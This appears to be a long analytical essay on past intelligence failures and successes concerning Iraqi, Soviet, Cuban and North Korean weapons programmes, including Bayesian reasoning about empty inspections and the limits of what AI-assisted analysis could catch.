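After the invasion, investigators learned from Curveball's former supervisors that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret project began at his workplace. Travel records showed that he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have been at a production site where an accident killed 12 workers. Two trailers captured by coalition troops were almost certainly built to make hydrogen. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall shown in satellite pictures. Better pictures would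 not have exposed him sooner, because analysts had explained away pictures that were already good enough.

### More photographs and more trucks

The claim that Iraq had restarted chemical weapons production came mainly from satellite photographs. From March 2002, analysts saw tanker trucks at about 11 depots, of a distinctive kind that Iraq had used to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. The analysts reasoned that the trucks indicated chemical weapons, that so many trucks meant Iraq had already distributed the weapons to its forces, and that it must therefore have made more within the past year. The estimate did not account for how the uncertainty in these three inferences compounded. If each had an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all three were right would be only about 51% (0.8^3).

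The apparent increase in truck traffic may have been a result of increased satellite coverage. The United States more than doubled its coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites in 2001 and 2002, and expanded it again in March 2002, the month the extra trucks appeared. It had never regularly photographed some of the depots before, including Al Musayyib, one of the two sites that analysts found most suspicious. The analysts had no earlier pictures of these depots for comparison, but not all of them knew this. After the war, imagery analysts re-examined the Al Musayyib images and concluded that they showed routine maintenance and logistics.

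AI surveillance would make it easier to repeat this mistake on a larger scale. With ten times as many images, software will find many more trucks even if the number of trucks is unchanged. The simple remedy is to count sightings per image instead of total sightings, but the analyst has to know how the collection has changed.

### Why Iraq looked guilty

In *Misreading Intentions*, a classified review from January 2006, the CIA examined how it had interpreted Iraq's behaviour. The National Security Archive's *The CIA Iraq 'mea culpa'* (2012) reports that the CIA blamed analysts for not looking at Iraq's deceptions "through an Iraqi prism".

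Iraq did hide weapons at first. In 1991 Saddam expected the inspections to be short and ineffective, so he declared only part of what he had. According to passages quoted by Time, Iraq secretly destroyed much of the rest when the inspections proved more intrusive. Because it did so in secret, Iraq lost the chance to prove that the weapons were gone. Inspectors could not match its records with its past production, and in 2002 American analysts used those gaps to argue that Iraq still had chemical stocks and Scuds.

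Iraq kept lying about its past programmes until Kamil defected. It then handed over many documents, most of which seem to have been accurate. Because they also showed how much Iraq had concealed before, its greater honesty made it look less trustworthy. The PJ Media article *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012) quotes the CIA's admission that analysts "did not spend adequate time examining the premise" that Iraq had changed by the end of 1995.

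Saddam, for his part, thought the CIA was much better at spying than it was, according to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*. If he assumed the agency already knew his weapons were gone, he may have seen little need to prove it.

### How much an empty inspection should change a belief

UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned in November 2002, according to the National Security Archive. By February 2003 their head, Hans Blix, had reported no evidence of remaining weapons or significant programmes. The CIA had already interpreted a lack of findings as a sign of concealment rather than a reason for doubt, writing in a memorandum about the mobile factories that "years of fruitless searches" by the earlier inspectors "indicate they are well hidden".

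Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows what is wrong with this. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that Iraq has weapons. If it does, an inspection has a 70% chance of finding nothing. If it doesn't, the inspection is certain to find nothing. The probability that Iraq has weapons after one empty inspection is then

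(0.8 × 0.7) ÷ (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.56 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 74%.

After three independent inspections that find nothing, the 0.7 becomes 0.7^3, or 0.343, and the probability falls to about 58%. A fourth such inspection lowers it to just below 50%.

An analyst who treats an empty inspection as a sign of good hiding has in effect raised the chance of finding nothing in an armed Iraq from 70% to 100%. An inspection is then equally likely to find nothing whether or not Iraq has weapons, so the probability that it has them stays at 80% after any number of empty inspections. Becoming more confident is a worse mistake, because an empty result can raise that probability only if inspectors are more likely to find nothing in an armed country than in a disarmed one.

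But a reasonable version of the argument from hiding is that inspections, like repeated looks for a launcher, may all fail for the same reason. Suppose that, if Iraq has weapons, there is an even chance that it has hidden them where inspectors will never look. If they are anywhere else, each inspection has a 40% chance of finding nothing. The first inspection then has a 70% chance of finding nothing if weapons exist (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4), but later ones are less informative.

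| Empty inspections | Independent inspections | Even chance that the hiding place is perfect | Empty result treated as good hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 74% | 74% | 80% |
| 3 | 58% | 68% | 80% |
| 10 | 10% | 67% | 80% |

In the middle case, the analyst is right to conclude after several empty inspections that any weapons must be very well hidden. But the empty inspections also make it less likely that there are any weapons, a point the CIA memorandum left out. The probability that weapons exist then levels off at two-thirds, and only records or testimony about what happened to the old weapons could lower it much further.

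The analysts of 2002 also had good reason to think that inspectors could miss things. UN teams had worked in Iraq for about four years before it admitted to its biological weapons. If each inspection has a 95% chance of missing weapons that exist, ten independent inspections that find nothing lower the probability that Iraq has weapons only from 80% to about 71%. Analysts could therefore reasonably have disagreed about how much to lower their estimates, but leaving them unchanged was reasonable only if they thought inspections were useless.

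### Whether better analysis would have found the truth

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that better analysis would have made the agencies less confident without leading them to the right answer. Iraq had used chemical weapons, had deceived inspectors for years, and was accepting severe economic sanctions that it could apparently have ended by cooperating fully. A ruler with nothing to hide had no obvious reason to behave like this. Careful analysts would have dropped Curveball and taken the tubes less seriously, but in Jervis's view they would still have thought it more likely than not that Iraq had active programmes.

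The WMD Commission did not blame the agencies for suspecting that Iraq had kept some weapons, but it thought they "should have been less wrong" and more candid about how little they knew. It also doubted that better access would have settled the question. Only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to halt nuclear work and destroy stocks. Some Iraqi generals and senior defence officials believed there was a plan to use chemical weapons to defend Baghdad, though they had no direct knowledge of one. A machine that intercepted and transcribed all their conversations might have picked up sincere references to weapons that did not exist.

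Jervis's argument seems right about October 2002, but weaker about March 2003. By then inspectors had been back in Iraq for months, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. Good analysts could have reached the right answer before the invasion, at least on the nuclear question. The State Department's intelligence bureau had nearly done so in its dissent to the October estimate, where it found no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme. The biological and chemical questions were harder, because a small stock takes up little room and many civilian plants could make the agents.

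### The dispute over political pressure

The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the estimates, and every analyst it asked denied having altered a judgement because of it. Butler's review also found no deliberate distortion by politicians. Other countries' services had made the same basic mistake, and Curveball's reports had begun to raise American estimates in 2000, before Bush took office.

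Critics thought the inquiries had the wrong focus. SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* notes that the WMD Commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the agencies' sudden shift to firmer views in October 2002 suggested, but did not prove, undue influence. The truck photographs arrived in the same year and may explain part of the shift. In 2005 the Carnegie Endowment also drew attention to a passage deep in the commission's report about two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after questioning Curveball. This is good evidence that CIA analysts could be punished for expressing doubt, but it doesn't show that the White House was responsible.

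Pressure can also influence analysts without anyone giving an order. The Department of Energy was right about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, based on thin reports about magnets, staff and African uranium. One of its analysts denied any political pressure, yet told the WMD Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war and say" that Iraq wasn't rebuilding it. A former senior intelligence officer said the department's position had "made sense politically but not substantively". People who know what their client expects may check a welcome report less carefully than an unwelcome one, even if they feel no pressure.

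There is less doubt that politicians conveyed more certainty than the evidence allowed. Butler found that the British government's public dossier of September 2002 left out intelligence officials' warnings about the limits of what they knew. RFE/RL (2004) reports that this may have led readers to think there was "fuller and firmer intelligence" than there was. Butler also said the dossier should not have included the prominent claim that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes.

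### Which of these errors a machine could catch

Several of the worst mistakes were failures to connect facts that somebody in government already had. Software that could search every agency's files would probably have matched the tubes to the rockets Iraq declared in 1996. It could also have shown that almost all the reports on mobile factories came from one man, and that an officially discredited source was still in use. An ordinary database would have solved much of the problem, but in 2005 the agencies had no system for tracing which finished reports depended on which sources, so it was hard to correct the record even after a source had been discredited.

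Machines should also be good at spotting crude forgeries. American reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger relied on documents that referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday, and cited an out-of-date law. The CIA received copies in October 2002 but took months to examine them properly. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the forgery as soon as it obtained them. Software would help here mostly by making the check take so little effort that nobody could put it off.

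These gains depend on which reports the machine is allowed to read. One source on chemical weapons also reported on missiles, nuclear work and biological weapons, which should have seemed suspicious in a country that kept its programmes strictly separate. No analyst noticed, because secrecy rules let each of them see only the reports on their own subject. A machine working under the same rules would have missed it too. Letting it read everything would make it more useful, but would also make a breach by an enemy more damaging.

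The Iraq Inquiry records the Senate committee's finding that the agencies presumed Iraqi guilt so strongly that they never used their formal procedures for challenging that presumption. Software could also provide such a challenge by estimating how likely each item of evidence would be if Iraq had no weapons. It would have rated the tubes, the trucks and the empty inspections as quite likely, and analysts would have had to defend their reading of each.

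A skilled liar like Curveball is harder for AI to detect. His story was detailed, consistent and technically sound, and a program that judged reports on those qualities would probably have rated it highly. Investigators exposed him by interviewing his supervisors and family and obtaining his travel records. A machine could have recommended those checks in 2000, and might have found some of the records, but it could not have made the foreign intelligence service hand him over for questioning. A hostile state could also use AI to invent sources whose stories contain fewer mistakes.

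A system trained on the agencies' files would also have learned their assumptions. Those files contained ten years of assessments describing Iraq as a practised deceiver, and they linked the tanker trucks with chemical weapons because of what the trucks had carried in the 1980s. Software could have recognised every truck correctly and still been wrong about what was inside. If several agencies consulted copies of the same model, their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right. The CIA made a similar mistake when it treated the Army center's uninformed view of the tubes as independent support.

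The person asking the question can also bias the answer. An official who asks whether the tubes could be used in centrifuges will get a truthful yes from a person or a machine. With a machine, an official who dislikes a doubtful answer can easily reword the question, try again, and pass on only the most useful reply. A record of every question and answer would let a later inquiry see this selection, but it would prevent the mistake only if someone with the authority to object read it before the decision.

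## What defectors and archives later revealed: Soviet biological weapons and Cuba in 1962

The Iraq Survey Group could check the American estimates because an army had occupied Iraq. Nobody occupied the Soviet Union, so outsiders have learned about its secret weapons from people who left, officials who eventually talked, and released or copied documents. Historians can compare this evidence with declassified estimates from the time to see what the searchers got right.

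The comparison can mislead. Defectors may exaggerate, because their welcome depends partly on how important their information is. Archives contain only what officials chose to write down, and governments open only parts of them. The comparison also leaves out programmes that nobody ever disclosed, which makes intelligence services look better than they were. But the services keep many of their reports secret, which can make them look worse. The fullest history of the Soviet biological programme is a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they learned far more from interviews with former Soviet scientists and others than from declassified American records.

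### A treaty without inspectors

In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain's draft had also banned research and provided for on-site checks, but American and Soviet negotiators dropped both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed.

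Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which the Soviet government presented as a civilian biotechnology organisation. Biopreparat and three ministries ran 40 to 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. The whole programme involved about 65,000 people, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the 2012 history.

*The Probability of Soviet Employment of BW and CW* records that in the early 1950s American agencies already thought it "highly probable" that the Soviet Union had an extensive biological weapons programme. They produced another estimate in 1964 and were updating it in 1969, according to the CIA's *Secretariat Summary of USIB Agenda for 13 February* (1969). But Leitenberg and Zilinskas rate American intelligence from the 1970s, when the programme expanded greatly, as "meager and often of dubious value".

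### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt published the first report in the West that October. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the American response through declassified papers. The CIA at first treated an accident at a suspected weapons laboratory as only one possible explanation. As more details emerged, analysts went back to satellite pictures and intercepts from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and learned that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city.

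The United States had therefore collected useful pictures months before anyone understood them. Software that compares every new picture with older ones could probably have flagged the trucks within days. Analysts would then have known there was an emergency at the site, but they would still have had to find out what kind.

In March 1980 a committee of American agencies, the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee, reviewed the evidence. Its *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* describes Compound 19 as a long-suspected facility and gives a "high probability" that it still had an active biological warfare programme. The State Department agreed that the accident involved biological warfare stocks, but thought there was too little evidence of current production.

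The CIA also consulted Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, and he was sceptical. Most of the intelligence came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. The same agencies were also accusing the Soviet Union's allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, which later proved unsubstantiated. In 1988 Soviet physicians presented the meat explanation at meetings in the United States, and the next year Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

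Investigators could not visit the city until after the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's new president, had been the regional party chief in 1979. In February 1992 he told President George H. W. Bush that an accident at a weapons facility had caused the outbreak, and in May he publicly blamed the military. Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk that June and returned in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team relied on interviews, gravestones, pathologists' notes and a list the government had used to compensate families.

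In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) mapped where 66 patients had probably been in the first week of April. Sixty of the locations were in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from Compound 19. Livestock had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. Airport records showed that the wind had blown in this direction for most of 2 April, but rarely during the rest of the month. Five patients lived and worked elsewhere in the city but had attended army reserve classes, which began on 2 April, next to Compound 19. Contaminated meat could hardly have produced this pattern, and Meselson now agreed with the intelligence agencies that the anthrax had escaped from the military site.

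The two sides still disagreed about how much had escaped. Meselson and colleagues estimated less than a gram, an amount that could have come from defensive research, which the treaty permits. The Defense Intelligence Agency's public report *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) had put the release at up to 10 kilograms, at least 10,000 times as much. Veterans of the old American programme thought Meselson's figure was absurdly low, and a senior Soviet defector later said that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale. The defector's account makes a weapons purpose much more likely, whatever the size of the leak.

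The American agencies were right about the source of the outbreak but probably overstated its size. The Defense Intelligence Agency repeated reports of hundreds of deaths and possibly more than 1,000 cases, but Meselson's team documented 66 deaths and 11 survivors. The full toll remains uncertain because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records (*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, 2026).

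### What the defectors added

The West knew something about the Soviet programme before insiders defected, according to Christopher Davis, a British defence intelligence officer who debriefed the first of them. In the PBS Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, he says that by the mid-to-late 1980s he and his colleagues firmly believed that the Soviet Union had a substantial secret offensive programme. They knew "quite a lot of the bones" but had little detail about the weapons. In its 1986 report, the Defense Intelligence Agency also accused the Soviet Union of developing and producing biological weapons.

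Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described a secret network that spanned the Soviet Union and had operated continuously since the early 1970s. Davis was most alarmed by its purpose. Western analysts had been debating whether the weapons were tactical, for use on a battlefield, or strategic, powerful enough to decide a war. The public American report of 1986 had emphasised battlefield use. Davis concluded from Pasechnik's account that much of the programme was strategic and included contagious diseases that could spread through civilian populations.

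Western services probably underestimated the scale of the Soviet programme before 1989, but some officials overestimated its reach after the defections. In the interview, Davis treats biological warheads on intercontinental missiles as something the Soviet Union had achieved. Leitenberg found no evidence of such warheads, and the 2012 history states that Soviet engineers never completed or tested a missile system of this kind. Leitenberg argues that the weapons the Soviet military did have would have threatened Europe and China, and could not have reached the continental United States apart from Alaska.

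Pasechnik's evidence was specific enough for the United States and Britain to act on. They protested to Moscow in spring 1990 and raised the matter as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly denied that the programme existed, though Leitenberg reports that Politburo documents prove Gorbachev knew about it. Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in early 1992.

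Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in the autumn of 1992, according to the University of Maryland (2013). Yeltsin had already admitted that the programme existed, so Alibek mainly added detail. But Wampler and Blanton conclude from that detail that even the Reagan administration's accusations had understated the problem.

Two senior defectors and a president's confession did not give outsiders a complete picture of the Soviet programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) explains that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearances to learn about high-level decisions, and that the military officers who ran the programme have only ever denied that it existed or that it was offensive. It also describes the military part as larger and more important than the civilian part, and as unknown to outsiders. In 2014 the military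 part's three main laboratories were still closed to foreigners, and Leitenberg could not say when the programme had ended, or even whether it had.

### Why more pictures would not have settled it

Disease laboratories are dual-use, so they have weak signatures. The Defense Intelligence Agency described peaceful and military research in this field as "virtually indistinguishable". With more satellite pictures, analysts could have counted buildings and cars more accurately, but they would have learned little about the scientists' aims.

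Even site visits did not always settle the question. In January 1991 Davis joined a small British and American team that visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts had cleaned up beforehand and prepared civilian explanations. At one site the team found a steel test chamber with a badly dented door, and the hosts said workmen had hammered it to make it fit. At another, scientists described their work on how airborne particles travel over towns as pollution research, and Davis concedes that it could have been. He left convinced that the sites had done weapons work, but he already knew Pasechnik's account of the programme. Without it, he might have found some of the explanations merely odd.

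The American analysts who dismissed Iraq's explanation of its aluminium tubes reasoned in much the same way as Davis, but they were wrong. The main difference was their sources. Pasechnik had run one of the institutes, and British officials could question him for months, whereas the Americans had to rely on Curveball at second hand. A visitor with only a suspicion may interpret a dented door as confidently as one who already has a reliable account, but is more likely to be wrong.

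Soviet intelligence, by contrast, was looking for an American programme that did not exist. The United States announced the end of its biological weapons work in November 1969. But the FBI and the US Army had been feeding Moscow false information through a double agent, who continued to report until mid-1971 that the work was going on in secret. Soviet agencies never found out where it was supposedly happening. The 2012 history suggests that the deception may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating, though Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that it did not affect the decision to break the treaty.

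### The warheads in Cuba

A nuclear warhead has only one purpose, but it is small enough to keep indoors. On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 aircraft photographed Soviet missile bases under construction in western Cuba. But American intelligence never detected any nuclear warheads on the island or located the bunkers where Soviet troops stored them, according to the National Security Archive (2013), which has published translations of the Soviet documents.

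| Weapon | Nuclear warheads shipped | What American intelligence found |
|---|---|---|
| R-12 medium-range missile | 36 | The missile sites, but no warheads |
| R-14 longer-range missile | 24, which stayed on the ship | No warheads |
| FKR short-range cruise missile | 80 | The missile, which analysts mistook for a non-nuclear coastal defence weapon |
| Luna battlefield rocket | 12 | The launchers, but no warheads |
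| Il-28 bomber | 6 bombs | The aircraft, but no bombs |

These figures add up to 158 warheads, including 98 tactical warheads in the last three rows. Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, reaches the same total by adding the cargoes of two ships, which carried 90 and 68 warheads. Sources differ by two days on when the second ship arrived. Soviet submarines carried four more warheads on torpedoes, so some totals may be slightly higher.

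The tactical weapons became widely known in January 1992, when Anatoly Gribkov, a Soviet general who had helped plan the deployment, described them at a conference in Havana. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, was shocked and later said, "We never in the world believed he had tactical nuclear weapons."

McNamara's memory was not entirely reliable. *The Missiles of November, December, January, February* (Coleman, 2007) cites a secret White House recording from 26 October 1962, which shows that Kennedy and his advisers heard about the Luna launchers during the crisis and knew they could carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. The State Department's then intelligence chief mentioned tactical nuclear weapons in a 1967 book, though he later said there had been no concrete evidence that the warheads were there. Coleman argues that the administration knew of the risk and chose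 to accept it, while the National Security Archive thinks American planners discounted it. Either way, they did not know how large the risk was. Most of the tactical warheads were for the FKR, which analysts had misidentified, so an official who worried about every Luna would have accounted for only 12 warheads and missed 80.

The documents also cast doubt on Gribkov's claim that Moscow had authorised the commander in Cuba to use tactical nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded. Historians found that the defence minister had never signed the order, and on 27 October Moscow explicitly forbade their use without its permission. Gribkov and other veterans maintained that commanders had received the authorisation orally before they left for Cuba, which the written record can't disprove. With or without authorisation, the troops were able to fire the weapons, because they didn't need a code from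 Moscow.

When Kennedy's advisers discussed an air strike, they knew where many of the missiles were, but not where any of the warheads were. Destroying a missile can make its warhead useless, so they could strike the missiles without finding every bunker. An invasion would have been far more dangerous, because Soviet troops could have attacked the landing force and the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay with weapons that the planners had misidentified or discounted.

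The Americans also failed to notice the warheads leaving. Soviet troops shipped the 98 tactical weapons home on 1 December 1962, more than a month after Moscow agreed to withdraw its longer-range missiles. Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet envoy in Havana, had told Fidel Castro that "even with ground inspections, it is practically impossible to find the warheads". Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official during the crisis, later argued that if Washington had known about the weapons, it would have struggled to verify that none remained.

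Modern equipment would probably have corrected some of these errors. Sharper pictures and a good library of Soviet weapons might have distinguished the FKR from the coastal missile, and continuous tracking might have led analysts from the ships to the bunkers. But no photograph of a Luna launcher could have shown which kind of warhead its crew had. Human sources had not helped much either. Refugees were already reporting Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1959, three years before the Soviet Union sent the missiles that caused the crisis, and the intelligence file on their claims for that year alone was reportedly four inches thick.

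### Whether software could replace the insider

An AI system could read far more scientific papers, purchase records, job histories and intercepted messages than any team of analysts. How much it could learn would depend on the country. Purchase records helped to expose Iraq's biological programme because Iraq imported much of what it needed, but Davis says that the Soviet network had its own factories to build equipment. Soviet publications would have been ambiguous, since the government really was trying to modernise its civilian biology. Staffing records look more promising, because it would be hard to hide the careers, housing and travel of 65,000 people from software that can link scattered records, though it might be possible to hide those of 50 people.

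Intercepted messages are the closest substitute for an insider because they can reveal what people intend. In November 1962 Castro told Cuba's representative at the United Nations that "we possess tactical nuclear weapons". If American intelligence had intercepted and decoded that message, it would have learned something that thousands of photographs had not shown. But messages can be obscure or wrong. Politburo papers referred to the biological weapons programme as "Special Problems", and Leitenberg found that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo. Yeltsin said he had believed that the military scrapped its Sverdlovsk production facilities after the outbreak, when it had only moved them, so anyone listening to him at the time would have heard a sincere but false statement.

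AI would probably help most by combining clues that are weak on their own. Suppose, in an invented example, that a country has 1,000 biological institutes and ten of them do secret weapons work. A program that analyzes publications has a 90% chance of flagging each weapons institute and a 5% chance of flagging each innocent one. A second program, which analyzes purchase records, is equally accurate, and its errors are independent of the first program's.

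| Which institutes to investigate | Weapons institutes flagged, out of 10 | Innocent institutes flagged, out of 990 | Chance of flagging all ten weapons institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those flagged from publications | 9 | about 50 | 35% |
| Those flagged by both programs | about 8 | 2 or 3 | 12% |
| Those flagged by either program | 9.9 on average | about 97 | 90% |

About three-quarters of the institutes that both programs flag will be weapons institutes. Investigating only those would work very well for a government deciding where to recruit spies or request inspections, but it would usually miss at least one weapons institute. A government that wants to find all ten has to consider every institute that either program flags, and more than 90% of those are innocent. Someone then has to find out what each one is really doing, which is the task for which an insider is hardest to replace.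 The programs' errors may also be less independent than this example assumes, because a single cover story can shape both an institute's publications and its purchases, and AI could help the hider keep the two consistent.

Medical records might also reveal a hidden weapons programme. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* examines how the pattern of an outbreak can point to a laboratory, and notes that inhaled anthrax is rare enough in nature to be suspicious. Software with access to Sverdlovsk's hospital admissions might have flagged the outbreak in the first week. But the Soviet government controlled those records, and this method works only if a programme has an accident that makes people ill.

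A direct test of whether software can replace insiders would use only records that outsiders could have obtained before Pasechnik defected. The software would have to pick out Biopreparat's weapons institutes from a much larger number of ordinary ones, and testers would count both misses and false alarms. Today's language models would have an unfair advantage because they were trained on histories that name the weapons institutes. Testers could remove the names, but a model might still identify an institute from its location or research. The test also could not include programmes that nobody has exposed.

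## A case without an answer: North Korea

Much of the truth about Iraq, the Soviet Union and Cuba eventually came from an occupying army, defectors and archives, but nothing comparable has happened for North Korea. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lost access in April 2009, and the agency has since followed the nuclear programme through satellite images and open sources. Outsiders don't know how many sites North Korea has, so they cannot calculate what share they have missed. They can still count how often they were surprised and how often experts disagreed.

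A state planning a disarming strike would face the same problem. Published estimates of the arsenal range from about 50 to 150 warheads. An attacker that destroyed 60 might have destroyed the whole arsenal or left as many as 90 warheads.

Most of the public search has been for the plants that make bomb material rather than for warheads. A bomb needs either plutonium, which comes from a reactor, or highly enriched uranium. North Korea enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, which it connects in groups called cascades. These are the machines that American analysts wrongly thought Iraq was building. Analysts estimate the number of North Korean warheads largely from how much material the plants could have made.

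### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret underground plutonium plant near the village of Kumchang-ri. According to the Arms Control Association, the site was 40 kilometres from Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear centre. North Korea had frozen its known plutonium facilities under a 1994 agreement with the United States, so a hidden one would have been a serious breach.

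The evidence was circumstantial. *Kumchangni*, the Federation of American Scientists' profile of the site, lists South Korean reports of a 400,000-cubic-metre excavation, high-voltage wire around an artificial lake, and a large military guard. A South Korean opposition politician said the wiring, the dam and the presence of elite engineers proved the site was nuclear. Quinones was more cautious in *North Korea's Underground Construction*. He had been the State Department's North Korea desk officer and had seen on visits that the country put many kinds of facility underground. He wanted an inspection before anyone drew conclusions.

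North Korea at first said the tunnels were for storing food and asked for $300 million to let Americans in. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* records that North Korea settled for food aid and later received 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million. In May 1999, 14 Americans spent three days at the site and measured and filmed every underground area, according to the official statement in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). Almost all the tunnels were still bare rock, and nobody had ever installed equipment in them. Their size and layout were unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly suited to a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. A second team found the tunnels unchanged a year later, according to the *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

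The inspection showed that Kumchang-ri contained no reactor, so any claim that it did was a false alarm. But it couldn't establish what the tunnels were for. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999), the State Department's spokesman said that construction had not reached the stage at which nuclear equipment would normally appear. Officials also concluded that the site could support a plutonium plant in future, after substantial changes. North Korea had had at least five months' notice, though the team saw no sign that it had hidden anything. If it had once planned a nuclear plant there and then abandoned it, the inspectors would probably have found the same bare rock.

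### Two thousand centrifuges in a familiar building

Starting in 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, but by 2007 they admitted that their evidence was sketchy. Arms Control Wonk's *North Korea’s uranium*, a collection of posts on the dispute, includes a March 2007 post titled "The Incredible Shrinking HEU Program" (HEU is highly enriched uranium).

In November 2010 North Korean officials took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, and two Stanford colleagues to Yongbyon. Hecker (2010) writes in *A Return Trip to North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* that he expected a few small centrifuge cascades at most. Instead, he looked down from an observation deck on a modern hall that his hosts said held 2,000 centrifuges. He had visited the same building in February 2008, when it was a disused workshop for reactor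 fuel rods. The North Koreans said they had begun converting it in April 2009, the month they expelled the inspectors.

More photographs might not have prevented this surprise. 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021) shows that a commercial satellite had photographed the building during its renovation in November 2009. On the same visit Hecker saw a small reactor under construction, which analysts had already identified from overhead pictures. Its foundation pit measured about 40 by 50 metres. Analysts were looking at the right place but failed to recognise the centrifuge hall, which from above was just a long building with a new blue roof.

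The visit proved that a large plant existed, but Hecker had to rely on his hosts for much of the rest. They told him how many centrifuges it had, that it was running, and that it made only low-enriched uranium for the new reactor. They put its enrichment capacity at 8,000 separative work units (SWU) a year. Hecker calculated that the same machines, reconnected, could produce up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. He worried most that an equal or larger plant might exist elsewhere, since this one had gone undetected in the middle of a known nuclear site.

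### The argument over Kangson

There was probably another, older plant. In 2001 North Korea began building a large hall on farmland outside Pyongyang. The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea’s First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018) quotes an American intelligence source as saying that the United States noticed the construction in 2007 but did not suspect a nuclear role until 2010.

The public learned of the site through a leak in 2018, when newspapers reported that American intelligence believed North Korea had a secret enrichment plant called Kangson, an old name for the town of Chollima. Jeffrey Lewis and his colleagues at the Middlebury Institute in California then searched the area by matching scenes from propaganda videos of leaders visiting local factories to buildings, ruling out each one they matched, which left one large building. Lewis calls the work exhausting in *North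 Korea's New Old Enrichment Site* (Lewis, Stein and LaFoy, 2018). Software could now do most of this matching quickly, but the team had a small area to search only because someone had revealed the name.

The building had a kilometre-long wall, its own housing, and a roof that was clear of snow in eight winter pictures while neighbouring roofs were covered. An American official confirmed that it was the site the intelligence agencies called Kangson, but Lewis said his team could not tell whether it was an enrichment plant.

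Olli Heinonen, formerly the IAEA's chief inspector, argued in 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) that the building was more likely a workshop for centrifuge parts. It had no visible air conditioning, which centrifuge halls need, and its windows suggested a heavy upper floor. Engineers normally bolt centrifuges to concrete pads too heavy for an upper storey, and would avoid putting them under a floor that might collapse in an earthquake. Governments watching the site had also reported no deliveries of the standard cylinders that carry uranium gas. Lewis took the lack of snow on the roof in January 2003 as a sign that enrichment might already have begun, but Heinonen noted that builders were still working inside.

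Two of Heinonen's arguments now look weaker. In June 2026 North Korea published photographs of a newer plant at Yongbyon that resembles Kangson from outside, and they appear to show centrifuges on both floors. The lack of cylinder sightings at Kangson was also poor evidence. 38 North calculated that the Yongbyon plant Hecker had walked through should have needed 300 to 400 cylinder transfers after 2012 if it ran at full capacity, yet no public source had reported one. Analysts could have missed transfers at Kangson too, although the governments watching it presumably had better satellites.

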